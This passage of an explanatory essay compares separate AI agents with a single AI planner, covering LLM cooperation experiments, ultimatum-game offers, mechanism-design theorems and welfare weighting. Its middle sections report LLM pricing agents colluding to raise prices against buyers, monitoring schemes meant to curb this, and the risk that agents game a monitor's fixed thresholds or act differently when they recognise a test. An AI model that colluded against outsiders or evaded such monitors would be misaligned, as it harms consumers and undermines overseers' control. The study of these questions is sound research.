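Two other experiments gave groups of AIs some form of government. Both build on GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which language models share a resource such as a fishery and most groups exhaust it. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added leaders who proposed a harvesting policy. Elected leadership increased the group's welfare by 55.4% and its survival time by 128.6%. The leader could see how much each agent had taken but couldn't enforce the policy, because each agent still chose its own harvest in private. The shared plan helped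 anyway, as the coin does in Bach or Stravinsky.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery wrote their own rules as short programs and voted on them. The rules could fine an agent, move resources or expel a member. In the harshest setting, the fishery couldn't support all five. The agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the group by removing someone, but almost never passed them.

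A planner that could ignore the vote would have carried out such a law and raised the group's total. But the expelled agent would have been worse off than under a policy that shared the shortage for as long as possible, so it had a reason to vote against the law.

*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) simulates a community of farmers and fishers, and compares central allocation of resources with several versions in which households made their own decisions. Downstream households did better under central allocation, but they also did better when households made their own decisions and paid a tax on the harm they caused others. Among the versions in which farming survived, the one with the tax produced the most wealth. One version without the tax came close to collapse. The versions also modelled households differently, so the comparison doesn't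 isolate the effect of central control. It does suggest that changing what separate agents pay for their actions can achieve some of what a central planner would.

### Offers in the ultimatum game

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to play the ultimatum game with stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The opponent was either a person or another AI, and the model either played for itself or advised a person. As responders, the models named the lowest share they would accept rather than accepting or rejecting actual offers.

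| Model | Average offer | Average minimum accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini came closest to the textbook player who cares only about money, while two models offered more than half, which is more than people usually offer. The models often described refusal as the main danger and a generous offer as the safest way to avoid it. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful assistants contributes to this, but they didn't test that explanation. They also caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its offer.

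Four of the models made less generous offers when the stakes were higher. For each tenfold increase in the stakes, the average offer fell by about 5 points for DeepSeek and Mistral, 9 for the larger Llama and 13 for the smaller one. It rose by about 6 points for Gemma and barely changed for GPT-5 mini.

Whether the opponent was a person or an AI mattered even more for some models. After adjusting for the stakes and for who was making the offer, DeepSeek offered people 27 points more than it offered AIs, while Gemma offered people 24 points less. The larger Llama's offers depended mainly on whose money it was dividing. With $10 at stake, it offered another AI about 92% when playing for itself, but only about 20% when advising a person.

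The models never played against each other, but their answers suggest that some pairs would lose the surplus to rejected offers. GPT-5 mini's average offer is lower than the average minimum that each of the other five models would accept. Torges expects a similar clash of standards between AIs from different developers.

Using the same model on both sides doesn't guarantee a deal. When DeepSeek advised a person on what to offer an AI, it recommended about 10%. When it played the AI receiving a person's offer, it demanded more than that, whatever the amount at stake. If both sides had followed DeepSeek's answers, they would have got nothing. A planner could impose a split instead, but GPT-5 mini and the larger Llama made such different offers that they would probably impose very different splits.

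Five of these six models are small enough to run on a laptop, and none was among the strongest of its time. The prompts also didn't give the models a goal. A company using an AI to negotiate would tell it to make money, and the generous offers might then disappear.

### Cooperation that harms outsiders

All these experiments counted cooperation between the players as a success, but in a market it can mean higher prices. Economists worried about this before language models existed. Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that simple pricing programs that learned by trial and error could settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating, as Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) recount in *Institutional AI*. Later researchers cautioned that some apparent collusion may occur because the programs haven't explored enough alternatives.

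Language models can also collude when they set prices, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) showed. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 ran two firms that each sold two products. The models kept notes between rounds but couldn't talk to each other, and nobody told them to collude. When each firm could make a different product more cheaply, they divided the market in all ten reported runs, with each firm almost monopolising its cheaper product.

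In a simplified version with one product, each unit costs 40 to make, and the price is 100 minus half the number of units sold, as in the demand curve that Lin and colleagues used. If two firms compete, each does best to sell 40 units when the other sells 40. The price is then 60, and each firm earns 800. If both sell only 30, the price rises to 70 and each earns 900. But if one sells 40 and the other 30, the first earns 1,000 and the second 750.

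For the firms, this is a prisoners' dilemma where cooperating means selling less. The table also includes the buyers, whose gain is the difference between the most they would pay and what they actually pay.

| Who decides | Units sold | Price | Firms' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two competing firms | 80 | 60 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Two colluding firms, or one owner of both | 60 | 70 | 1,800 | 900 | 2,700 |
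| A planner that counts everyone equally | 120 | 40 | 0 | 3,600 | 3,600 |

When the firms cooperate, they gain 200 and the buyers lose 700. A sole owner of both firms would do the same harm. An enforcer that upheld every agreement would make matters worse, since the firms could sign a contract that fined either of them for selling more than 30 units. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that the contracts and mediators that help AIs cooperate in their study could also help them collude.

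A singleton that counted the buyers' gains equally with the firms' would avoid the problem. It would also do better than competition, by setting the price equal to the cost. The firms would then earn nothing, so they would refuse to take part unless the singleton compensated them. In this example, the buyers gain 2,000 compared with competition and could pay the firms the 1,600 they lose. But the benefit depends on the singleton counting the buyers. If its goal left them out, its control of the whole market would only make the high price harder to undercut.

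### Institutional AI

Separate AIs could also compete under rules that protect outsiders. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose this in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. They argue that developers can't rely on training alone, because an AI may acquire goals its developers didn't intend or ignore its instructions when they get in the way of a goal. Even AIs that behave well alone may collude in a group. The researchers would therefore govern the whole group from outside, with monitoring, rewards and penalties that make following the rules each AI's best choice.

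The rules take the form of a governance graph, a public document that a computer can execute. It lists the possible statuses of an agent and what moves it from one to another. In the version that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested, a firm starts as active. If a monitoring program finds signs of collusion, the firm can receive a warning, then fines, then a temporary suspension from the market, and it can recover its status by competing again. Deterrence works if

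pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected size of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example above, each firm gains 100 by colluding. If the chance of a penalty is 25%, the penalty must be at least 400.

The researchers tested this in the two-firm market from Lin and colleagues' experiment, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs. Some firms faced no rules, some had a written ban on collusion in their prompts, and some faced the monitoring and penalties. Each condition had 90 runs. The researchers scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms specialised in and dominated separate products compared with ordinary competition.

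| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average score, same-model pairs | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.84 |
| Average score, mixed pairs | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |

The written ban made little difference, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more under it. Penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as same-model pairs, so using AIs from different developers offered no protection against collusion. In contrast, Cobben and colleagues found that mixed pairs cooperated less, but their models decided only once, while these firms could adjust to each other over many rounds.

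The penalties continually restrained the firms but didn't teach them to stop. The system issued 427 fines over the 90 runs, and 81 of those runs involved at least one warning, fine or suspension.

It is also unclear how much the buyers gained. The researchers scored collusion using the same two signs the monitoring program looked for, specialisation and market dominance, so a firm could have improved its score by avoiding those signs while still keeping prices high. Total profits fell by about 16%, but that figure partly reflects the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recognise that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds, and they have not yet tested markets with more than two firms or with firms that can talk to each other.

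Institutional AI gives the top authority a narrower job than a planner's. The authority doesn't choose how much each firm sells, so it doesn't need to calculate the best outcome for everyone. Unlike an enforcer that upholds whatever the parties agree, it is meant to break some of their agreements, and someone outside the market has to decide which ones. Even if it succeeds completely, it restores ordinary competition, which in the one-product example falls 400 short of what a well-informed planner could achieve.

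### How much the experiments say about advanced AI

There are good reasons to doubt that these games predict how advanced AIs would behave. The experimenters set the rules and usually gave the models a few fixed actions, whereas advanced AIs might rewrite their own code, hide their plans or change the game. Many of the experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, or small versions of newer ones. The same model could also switch from cooperating to defecting when the wording changed, so a cooperation rate from one set of prompts is a poor guide to how the model would behave in other settings.

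Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Cobben and colleagues looked for signs of this in the written reasoning of ten models and found them in only 0.34% of cases. That is reassuring, but a model's written reasoning may not include everything that affects its choice.

Studying particular properties of the agents is more useful than measuring their overall cooperation rate. Game theory identifies several that should also matter in more complicated settings, such as how much an agent values the future, whether it responds to another agent's record, and whether it keeps a promise even after it would do better by breaking it. An experimenter can vary one of these while holding the rest of the game fixed.

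Some of the experiments already do this. The energy study traced the failure to short-sightedness by comparing the models with optimisers that gave different weights to the future. In *CoopEval*, reputation worked badly partly because the models responded to it wrongly. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, although future rounds are what should make a good reputation valuable.

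Findings like these can guide the design of both kinds of system. If agents don't reward good behaviour, a reputation system won't keep a group of AIs cooperating, but contracts still might. If a model undervalues the future, putting it in charge of everyone won't correct that. But the findings apply only to the agents tested, and further training could change the relevant traits. Tewolde and colleagues suggest testing agents that developers have trained or equipped for a specific purpose, which would be closer to the AIs that might bargain for companies or governments.

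## What the single AI would have to know

In the earlier examples, the planner could pick the best outcome because it knew every payoff. A real planner would have to find out what the parties want, and the parties may gain by misleading it.

### A sale in which both sides can bluff

Suppose one AI owns an hour of computing time and another might buy it. The hour is worth s to the seller and b to the buyer. Each knows its own value, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A sale creates a gain of b − s, so the hour should change hands whenever b is above s. This happens half the time, with an average gain of 1/3, so the expected gain would be 1/6 if every such sale took place.

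A planner that knew both values could order the sale at a price halfway between them. If it has to ask, both sides have a reason to lie. If the seller's value is s = 0.3 and the buyer's is b = 0.7, honest answers give a price of 0.5, but a buyer that claims 0.5 pays only 0.4. If both sides misstate their values by too much, the planner will wrongly conclude that a sale would gain nothing.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of rules can fully solve this problem if it meets three conditions:

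- **Honesty:** each party does best by reporting its true value, as long as it expects the other to be honest.
- **Voluntary participation:** each party, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well as it would without trading.
- **Self-financing:** the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

The theorem covers one buyer, one seller and one indivisible object. It assumes that the values the two parties place on the object are independent, that the ranges of those values overlap, and that every value within each range is possible. It also assumes that both parties care only about their expected gain, counting money and the value of the object.

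Dropping the honesty condition wouldn't help. In any haggling game where both sides bluff, a coordinator could instead ask for their true values, work out how each would have bluffed, and carry out the result. Neither side would gain by lying to the coordinator, because if it could, it would also have gained by bluffing differently in the original game. This equivalence, known as the revelation principle, means that the theorem applies to haggling, auctions and central planners. It also applies to an AI, however intelligent, that relies on what the parties tell it and can neither pay them nor force them to take part.

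This is because getting honest reports requires a subsidy. One way to get them is to charge the buyer the seller's reported value, s, and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, b. Each party's report then affects only whether the sale happens, not the price that party faces, so lying can only make it miss a profitable sale or make an unprofitable one. But in the example the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.7, so someone else has to add 0.4. The shortfall always equals the gain from the sale, which is 1/6 on average. Entry fees can't cover it, because a buyer with a value near 0 or a seller with a value near 1 expects almost no gain and would refuse to pay. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no honest, voluntary and fully efficient arrangement needs a smaller subsidy on average.

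The best arrangement that meets all three conditions allows a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. If g is the gap between the values, its probability density is 1 − g for positive gaps, so the expected gains are

∫ g(1 − g) dg from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64 ≈ 0.141.

This is about 84% of the 1/6 that full efficiency would yield. Nearly 44% of the worthwhile sales don't happen, but they are the ones that would have produced the smallest gains.

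Two AIs can reach this result by themselves. In a game that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed, the buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2b/3 + 1/12. With s = 0.3 and b = 0.7, the prices are 0.45 and 0.55, and they trade at 0.5. If b is only 0.5, the buyer offers about 0.42, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2. In another equilibrium, the seller always asks for 1 and the buyer always offers 0, so they never trade. A planner could help by recommending the better equilibrium, but it couldn't raise the expected gains above 9/64.

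### Information, money and force

A singleton could still achieve full efficiency if, for example, it could observe the values directly, perhaps by reading the AIs' code or predicting their choices from past behaviour. It could then order every worthwhile sale at a price that benefits both sides, with no subsidy. This would be a benefit of greater intelligence, provided that the values exist in a readable form and the parties don't change their behaviour to mislead the singleton.

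A singleton could also pay the subsidy. The traders keep the money, so it isn't wasted, but the singleton needs a source of funds. For each pair of traders, the average subsidy is as large as the average gain from trade. If the singleton raised the money by taxing the same two traders, they would no longer be free to stay out.

Compelling both parties to take part removes the need for a subsidy. The economists d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet designed efficient, self-financing mechanisms of this kind. In the computing example, one version makes the buyer pay the seller

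1/4 + (b² − s²)/2,

where b and s are the reported values. The payment is due whether or not the hour changes hands, and if it is negative, the seller pays the buyer. A buyer that reports r gets the hour with probability r and expects to pay r²/2 + 1/12. Its expected gain is therefore br − r²/2 − 1/12, which is largest when r = b, so honesty is its best policy. The same holds for the seller.

An honest buyer with value b expects to gain b²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if b is below about 0.41. Sellers with values above about 0.59 also expect to lose. These parties would refuse to join if they could, and the mechanism would no longer work without them.

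The table compares the arrangements. The last row is for a profit-seeking broker, which Myerson and Satterthwaite also analysed. The broker controls the only channel for trade but can't force anyone to use it.

| Arrangement | Smallest gap that leads to a sale | Expected gains from trade | Average outside subsidy | Would anyone refuse to join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner observes both values | Any | 1/6 | 0 | No |
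| Planner subsidises trade | Any | 1/6 | 1/6 | No |
| Planner compels participation | Any | 1/6 | 0 | Yes |
| Best voluntary, self-financing rules | 1/4 | 9/64 | 0 | No |
| Profit-seeking broker | 1/2 | 1/12 | 0 | No |

The broker halves the gains from trade and keeps half of what remains. Central control with the wrong objective is therefore worse than letting the two AIs name prices.

Subsidies and compulsion depend little on better optimisation, because the payments can be worked out in a line of arithmetic. The singleton provides money for subsidies and power for compulsion, and a government could provide either. Intelligence helps a little with compulsion, because the right payments depend on how likely each value is, and a better forecaster would set them more accurately.

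The parties also don't have to be compelled to join if they sign up before either learns its own value. At that point each expects to gain 1/12 from the compulsory mechanism, so both would join voluntarily. An enforcer would then only have to hold them to the contract if one later learned that it was likely to lose. AIs that expect to trade often could sign such contracts in advance, but this wouldn't work for AIs that already know their values when they meet.

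### When separate AIs can trade efficiently

The theorem doesn't rule out efficient trade in every case. Myerson and Satterthwaite gave an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. The theorem doesn't apply because the values in between are impossible, and a fixed price of 2, which either side can refuse, produces every worthwhile sale. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that money and the object contribute separately to each party's payoff, and found that efficient trade is possible if the parties' payoffs don't depend too strongly on their private information.

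The loss from private information also shrinks as more traders join a market, which Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989) studied in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*. With many buyers and sellers, one trader's bluff has little effect on the price, so the trader has less reason to risk losing a good trade by bluffing. The research that *Efficient Bilateral Trade* reviews includes many proofs that trade approaches full efficiency in large markets. A large population of AIs trading standard goods may therefore lose little to private information. The problem is more serious when two AIs bargain over something unique, such as a territory or the terms of a merger.

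Who owns the object at the start also matters. Suppose each of the two AIs owns half of the hour, and they agree that whichever reports the higher value will buy the other's half for a third of that reported value. Neither knows whether it will buy or sell, so its reasons to overstate and understate its value cancel out. Each AI then does best by reporting honestly, both expect to gain, and the hour always goes to the AI that values it more.

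### Proving private information

Separate AIs could also avoid the problem if they could prove their values instead of just reporting them. When sellers can prove the quality of their products, for example, those with the best products will do so. Buyers will then assume the worst about sellers who offer no proof, which gives sellers of slightly lower quality a reason to offer it too. In many models, this continues until everyone has revealed their private information.

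But a party may stay silent because the proof would expose something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which one country offers another a share of a disputed territory. The second country's army may be strong or weak. If it is strong, the country could prove this by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two sites is vulnerable, and the first country could then attack that site.

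Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war would cost each side 10. The second country would win with probability 60% if it is strong and 20% if it is weak, so war is worth 50 to a strong country and 10 to a weak one. The first country thinks there is a 25% chance that its opponent is strong. If it offers 50, it avoids war and keeps 50. If it offers only 10, a weak opponent accepts and a strong one fights, which gives the first country 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 30 = 75 on average. It therefore makes the low offer, and if its opponent is strong, they fight a war that costs them 20 in total. The strong country could prevent the war by admitting inspectors, but it won't if it expects them to help plan an attack.

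In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each player submits a program that decides what to do and what to reveal, depending on the other player's program. The second country's program could admit inspectors only if the first country's program rules out an attack and will accept an agreed split. If the inspectors confirm that the army is strong, a 60–40 split gives each country 10 more than war would.

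DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player, knowing its own private information, expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it. Earlier results of this kind also required that nobody would gain by lying, which is the requirement that causes the trouble in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. DiGiovanni and Clifton could drop it because in their model a player can refuse to disclose its information but can't fake it. The buyer and seller of computing time could each prove their values to a program committed to splitting the gain, and complete every worthwhile sale without a planner.

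To put this into practice, DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted Oesterheld's program, which cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent. In their version, cooperating means disclosing the information and then acting as agreed. A shared random signal makes all the programs cooperate unconditionally at the same moments, which ends the chain of simulations. A player can exploit this unconditional cooperation, but if its probability is 1%, deviating gains the player at most about 2% of the game's highest payoff.

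An AI that shows its code may also reveal the information it wanted to disclose only conditionally. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested that the AIs place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies could read each other in full but report only what their programs had agreed to disclose, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything more. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time were transparent enough. AIs from different developers might also be unable to understand each other's commitments.

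Even perfect disclosure doesn't settle how to divide the gain. If the buyer and seller both know that the hour is worth 0.7 to the buyer and 0.3 to the seller, they still have to divide the 0.4 difference, as in the ultimatum game. They could also both submit uncooperative programs, as in the prisoners' dilemma.

If technology lets a singleton read an AI's values, it may let other AIs read them too. The singleton would still have an advantage because it could inspect an AI without that AI's consent, while separate AIs would have to agree on safeguards first.

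### Knowledge that is hard to report

Some knowledge never reaches a planner even if nobody wants to hide it. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge relevant to running an economy concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as a half-empty lorry or surplus stock. People often can't put this knowledge into words, and it may be out of date by the time it reaches a planning board. Hayek was replying to Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who thought that a well-informed board could run an economy efficiently.

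Prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it. Acemoglu (2023) recounts Hayek's example of tin. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and people use less of it without having to know why it is scarcer. Hayek also thought markets reveal information nobody had before, so a planner couldn't get it by asking everyone.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI weakens this case for decentralisation in two ways. It can turn know-how into data that a central office can store and copy, and it lets that office process far more data at once. They point to Walmart, whose central systems analyse sales in every store, and to the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields, whose headquarters in the 1980s was already telling its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

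Their model compares a headquarters that owns all the assets of a business with local managers who each own their own. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction raises the value of extra investment, and α the share of that value that a manager could achieve alone. With two managers whose knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is better if

λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, joint direction has to raise the value of extra investment by more than 60%. With N similar managers and a headquarters that can process information about only K of their assets, the condition becomes

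λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

For 100 managers and α = 0.2, central ownership does better whenever λ is above about 12 if headquarters can handle 10 assets, or above about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. It can also do better when λ is lower. The model concerns people's incentives to invest in a business, so it doesn't show how well one AI could run a world. But in the model, whether Hayek's claim holds depends on costs that technology can change.

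Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can also flow from the centre to local managers. In a restaurant franchise, headquarters often holds the expertise in marketing and supply chains, while the local managers follow a manual. An AI that supplied this expertise to a single restaurant would make it less dependent on headquarters. Whether AI centralises decisions then depends on which knowledge it makes easier to move, and on how many people have access to it.

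Others think more computing power wouldn't answer Hayek's objection. The AI company Thinking Machines says central planning failed because of the nature of productive knowledge, "not because of insufficient intelligence", according to a Wall Street Journal report that DBx (2026) quotes. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* notes that Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962 to solve the same problem, and argues that even a superintelligence would need prices. A singleton could meet this objection by running markets inside its own domain, but it would then rely on decentralised decisions for much of its success.

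Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves acknowledge some limits. AI systems still handle rare situations badly because they have little data about them. And if AI multiplies the number of things that can happen in an economy, the planner has more to keep track of even as its capacity grows.

The evidence from retailing supports only part of their case. Sales data record what customers bought at the prices on offer, not the most they would have paid. A planner could learn more by varying the prices, but customers who noticed might hold off buying to get a lower one, which would bring back the problem of bluffing. AI makes recorded facts much easier to gather, but it helps less with facts that people have a reason to hide or that nobody has discovered yet.

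Separate AIs could also use cheaper information, without any of them needing to see the whole system. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a robot that gets a request for help from a nearby robot. Before agreeing on a price, it pays an online agent for a summary of where other robots are. The agent provides verifiable evidence of how much information it has gathered.

### One AI in many places

A singleton that controlled factories, power stations and spacecraft would receive different information in each place, so its parts might fail to coordinate even if they shared a single goal. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), examines how hard it is to plan for such a system. One of its examples is two robots that push a box together, each with its own sensors and little time to communicate.

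A Markov decision process is a standard model of planning. At each step, the world is in some state, the controller acts, and the state and action determine a reward and the probabilities of the next state. The problem is to decide whether any plan can reach a given expected total reward within a fixed number of steps, which Bernstein and colleagues assume is smaller than the number of states.

| Who controls the system | What they observe | Difficulty |
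|---|---|---|
| One controller | The full state | P-complete |
| One controller | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents with one goal | Separate observations that may leave part of the state hidden | NEXP-complete |

P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P-complete problems are the hardest in that class but are still manageable. A controller that sees the full state can find the best action for each state at the last step, then work backwards.

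NEXP, short for nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, where each unit added to the problem's size can multiply the work. Finding a solution may take far longer. The hardest problems in the class are called NEXP-complete, and no method can solve all cases of such a problem in polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time. For a problem of size 20, a polynomial such as the cube gives 8,000, the exponential 2²⁰ is about a million, and the doubly exponential 2 raised to the power of 2²⁰ has more than 300,000 digits.

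PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and it lies between P and NEXP. A controller that sees only part of the state can combine everything it has observed into probabilities for the possible states and choose the best action given those. Two agents with separate observations can't do this, because each agent's best action depends on what the other will do in response to observations the first hasn't seen. The planner therefore has to choose both agents' complete sets of rules together.

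The proof uses a tiling puzzle to show how large those rules can become. The two agents each learn one position on a grid and have to name a tile for it. They lose a point if their tiles break the puzzle's constraints, for example by not matching when the positions are next to each other. A controller that saw both positions would only have to find two tiles that fit. The separate agents can't consult each other, so they need a tiling of the whole grid worked out in advance to be sure of success. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 has more than a million squares, yet the agents learn their positions in 40 steps.

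The agents in this model already share a goal, and a single planner writes the rules for both before they start, so putting one AI in charge doesn't remove the difficulty. Sharing observations does help. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a paper from 2026, notes that a channel that makes all observations public turns the problem back into a single-controller problem. If the combined observations reveal the full state, planning becomes as easy as in the first row of the table.

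Limited communication may not be enough. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication didn't change the worst-case difficulty in any class of problem they studied. This is compatible with the public-channel result if sending messages carries a penalty, because the agents then also have to plan when to send them. Goldman and Zilberstein also identified much easier special cases, including some solvable in polynomial time. The NEXP result concerns exact solutions to the hardest cases, so it doesn't rule out good approximate plans for ordinary ones.

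Distance limits how quickly the parts of a single AI can share information, however intelligent it is. Signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover has to make urgent decisions by itself. If a single AI were spread across both planets, its parts would have to act on different information, just as separate AIs would.

A single goal still helps, because parts that share it have no reason to lie to each other. A sole owner of both the buyer and the seller could compare the two values and send the computing time where it was worth more. Separate AIs can't assume such honesty, even with a perfect channel, and neither can a planner whose parties keep their own goals. The planner's own parts may share everything they observe, but it still has to learn the two values from the buyer and the seller, who have a reason to bluff.

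## What the single AI would maximise

A planner that knew every party's values would still need a goal of its own. In the sale of computing time, it could aim for the largest total gain, because the buyer could pay the seller for giving up the hour. When the parties want incompatible things and can't compensate each other, the planner has to weigh one party's wishes against another's. The usual proposal is to multiply each party's payoff by a weight and maximise the sum. The argument for this is strong when the parties agree about the facts, but it fails when they don't.

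### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the weighted sum from three premises:

- Each party ranks gambles by its own expected payoff.
- The planner also ranks gambles by an expected payoff, which may differ from any party's.
- If every party is indifferent between two options, so is the planner.

The theorem also assumes that everyone, including the planner, gives the same probabilities to the possible outcomes. The planner's payoff must then be

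W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

where each U is one party's payoff and each w is a fixed weight. The planner can also add a constant, but that never affects its choices.

To see why, suppose two AIs want the same computer. Each values getting it at 1, sharing it at 0.5 and going without at 0. Tossing a fair coin for the whole computer is also worth 0.5 to each, so both are indifferent between tossing and sharing, and the planner must be too. If the planner values the first AI getting the computer at w₁ and the second getting it at w₂, it values the toss at the average of w₁ and w₂. It must value sharing the same, and the weighted sum gives that value, 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂.

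The planner therefore can't give sharing a bonus for being equal. Someone who cares about equality might object that the toss always leaves one AI with nothing. The theorem doesn't refute that objection, but it implies that a planner that prefers equality must violate one of the premises.

The three premises also allow zero or negative weights, so the planner could ignore a party or work against it. Every weight is positive only if the planner also prefers any option that is better for one party and worse for none.

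### Weights and scales

The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be, or how to compare one party's payoffs with another's. With equal weights, the two concerts in Bach or Stravinsky tie at 3 (2 + 1 and 1 + 2). But if all of Beverley's numbers were doubled, they would still describe the same preferences, since she would make the same choices, including between gambles. The totals would become 4 for Bach and 5 for Stravinsky. So equal weights have no definite meaning until somebody chooses a common scale for the payoffs.

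Critics such as the economist Amartya Sen have therefore objected to treating the theorem as a proof of utilitarianism, the view that the right choice maximises total welfare. If the weights change whenever the scales do, the formula doesn't give everyone's welfare equal importance in any fixed sense. The Nash bargaining solution avoids this problem because rescaling doesn't change the outcome it selects.

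The planner needs to compare the parties' gains and losses, such as whether Beverley gains more from hearing Stravinsky than Alexis loses by missing Bach. It doesn't need to know which party is better off overall. One simple method sets each party's worst available outcome at 0 and its best at 1, but that would treat an AI that slightly prefers one colour of paint as having as much at stake as an AI that faces destruction.

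The forum post *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's separate argument for equal weights, which is that someone judging impartially should imagine having an equal chance of being put in anyone's place. The expected payoff is then the average of everyone's payoffs, so each person counts equally. But the judge still needs a common scale to compare being Alexis at one concert with being Beverley at the other.

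### Two mergers that the parties would refuse

Even if the parties agreed on weights and scales, they might refuse to hand control to an AI that maximised the sum. The computer engineer Wei Dai gave two examples in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). He had suggested in *trade or merge?* (2008) that AIs might do better by merging into a single successor than by trading.

In the first example, one AI wants at least 60% of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, and another wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both may fail, for example by fighting a destructive war or by converting half the universe each.

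Suppose a successor could reach the paperclip goal with probability 90% or the staple goal with probability 88%. If it maximises the sum of the two AIs' payoffs, it will pursue only paperclips, because 0.90 is more than 0.88. The staple AI can foresee this and will refuse to merge. A fair coin toss between the goals would give the paperclip AI a 45% chance of success and the staple AI a 44% chance. If each would have only a 30% chance in a war, both would prefer the toss. But the payoffs from the toss add up to only 0.89, so the successor would still choose paperclips.

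A maximiser of expected payoff never values a gamble above the best of its possible outcomes. It might be indifferent between paperclips, staples and a coin toss between the two, but it can't strictly prefer the toss. Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational by the usual standard might only agree to merge into an AI that isn't. In his view, standard decision theory was designed for individuals, while an AI may have to represent the beliefs and interests of a group.

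This example doesn't quite establish that, because the AIs could toss the coin first and then build a successor that pursues only the winner's goal. That successor would be an ordinary maximiser. The AIs would have to hand over their resources before the toss, or make the result binding in some other way, because the loser would want to withdraw. They would also have to agree on the odds. If each had a 30% chance of winning a war, both would gain from any toss that gave each goal at least a 35% chance, so they could still argue over who gets the better odds.

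In the second example, the AIs want the same things but disagree about the facts. They find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but their guesses differ because they started from different assumptions.

If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own guess, which is more than the 2 it gets from keeping the money. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a probability of about 45% and expect only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from trying it, so it would keep the money. Each original AI would regard this as a mistake and refuse to merge.

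If a coin toss before the merger again decided whose beliefs the successor adopts, both AIs would rather stay separate and try their own guesses, because each would expect the other's guess to waste money. They would agree to merge only if the successor took account of both sets of beliefs without averaging them.

### Giving more weight to the party that predicts better

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) found the general form such a successor must take. In his model, two parties choose a policy for a machine that will act for both. The policy specifies what the machine will do after every possible series of observations. Each party judges the policy by its own goals and beliefs, and Pareto optimality here refers to the payoffs they expect.

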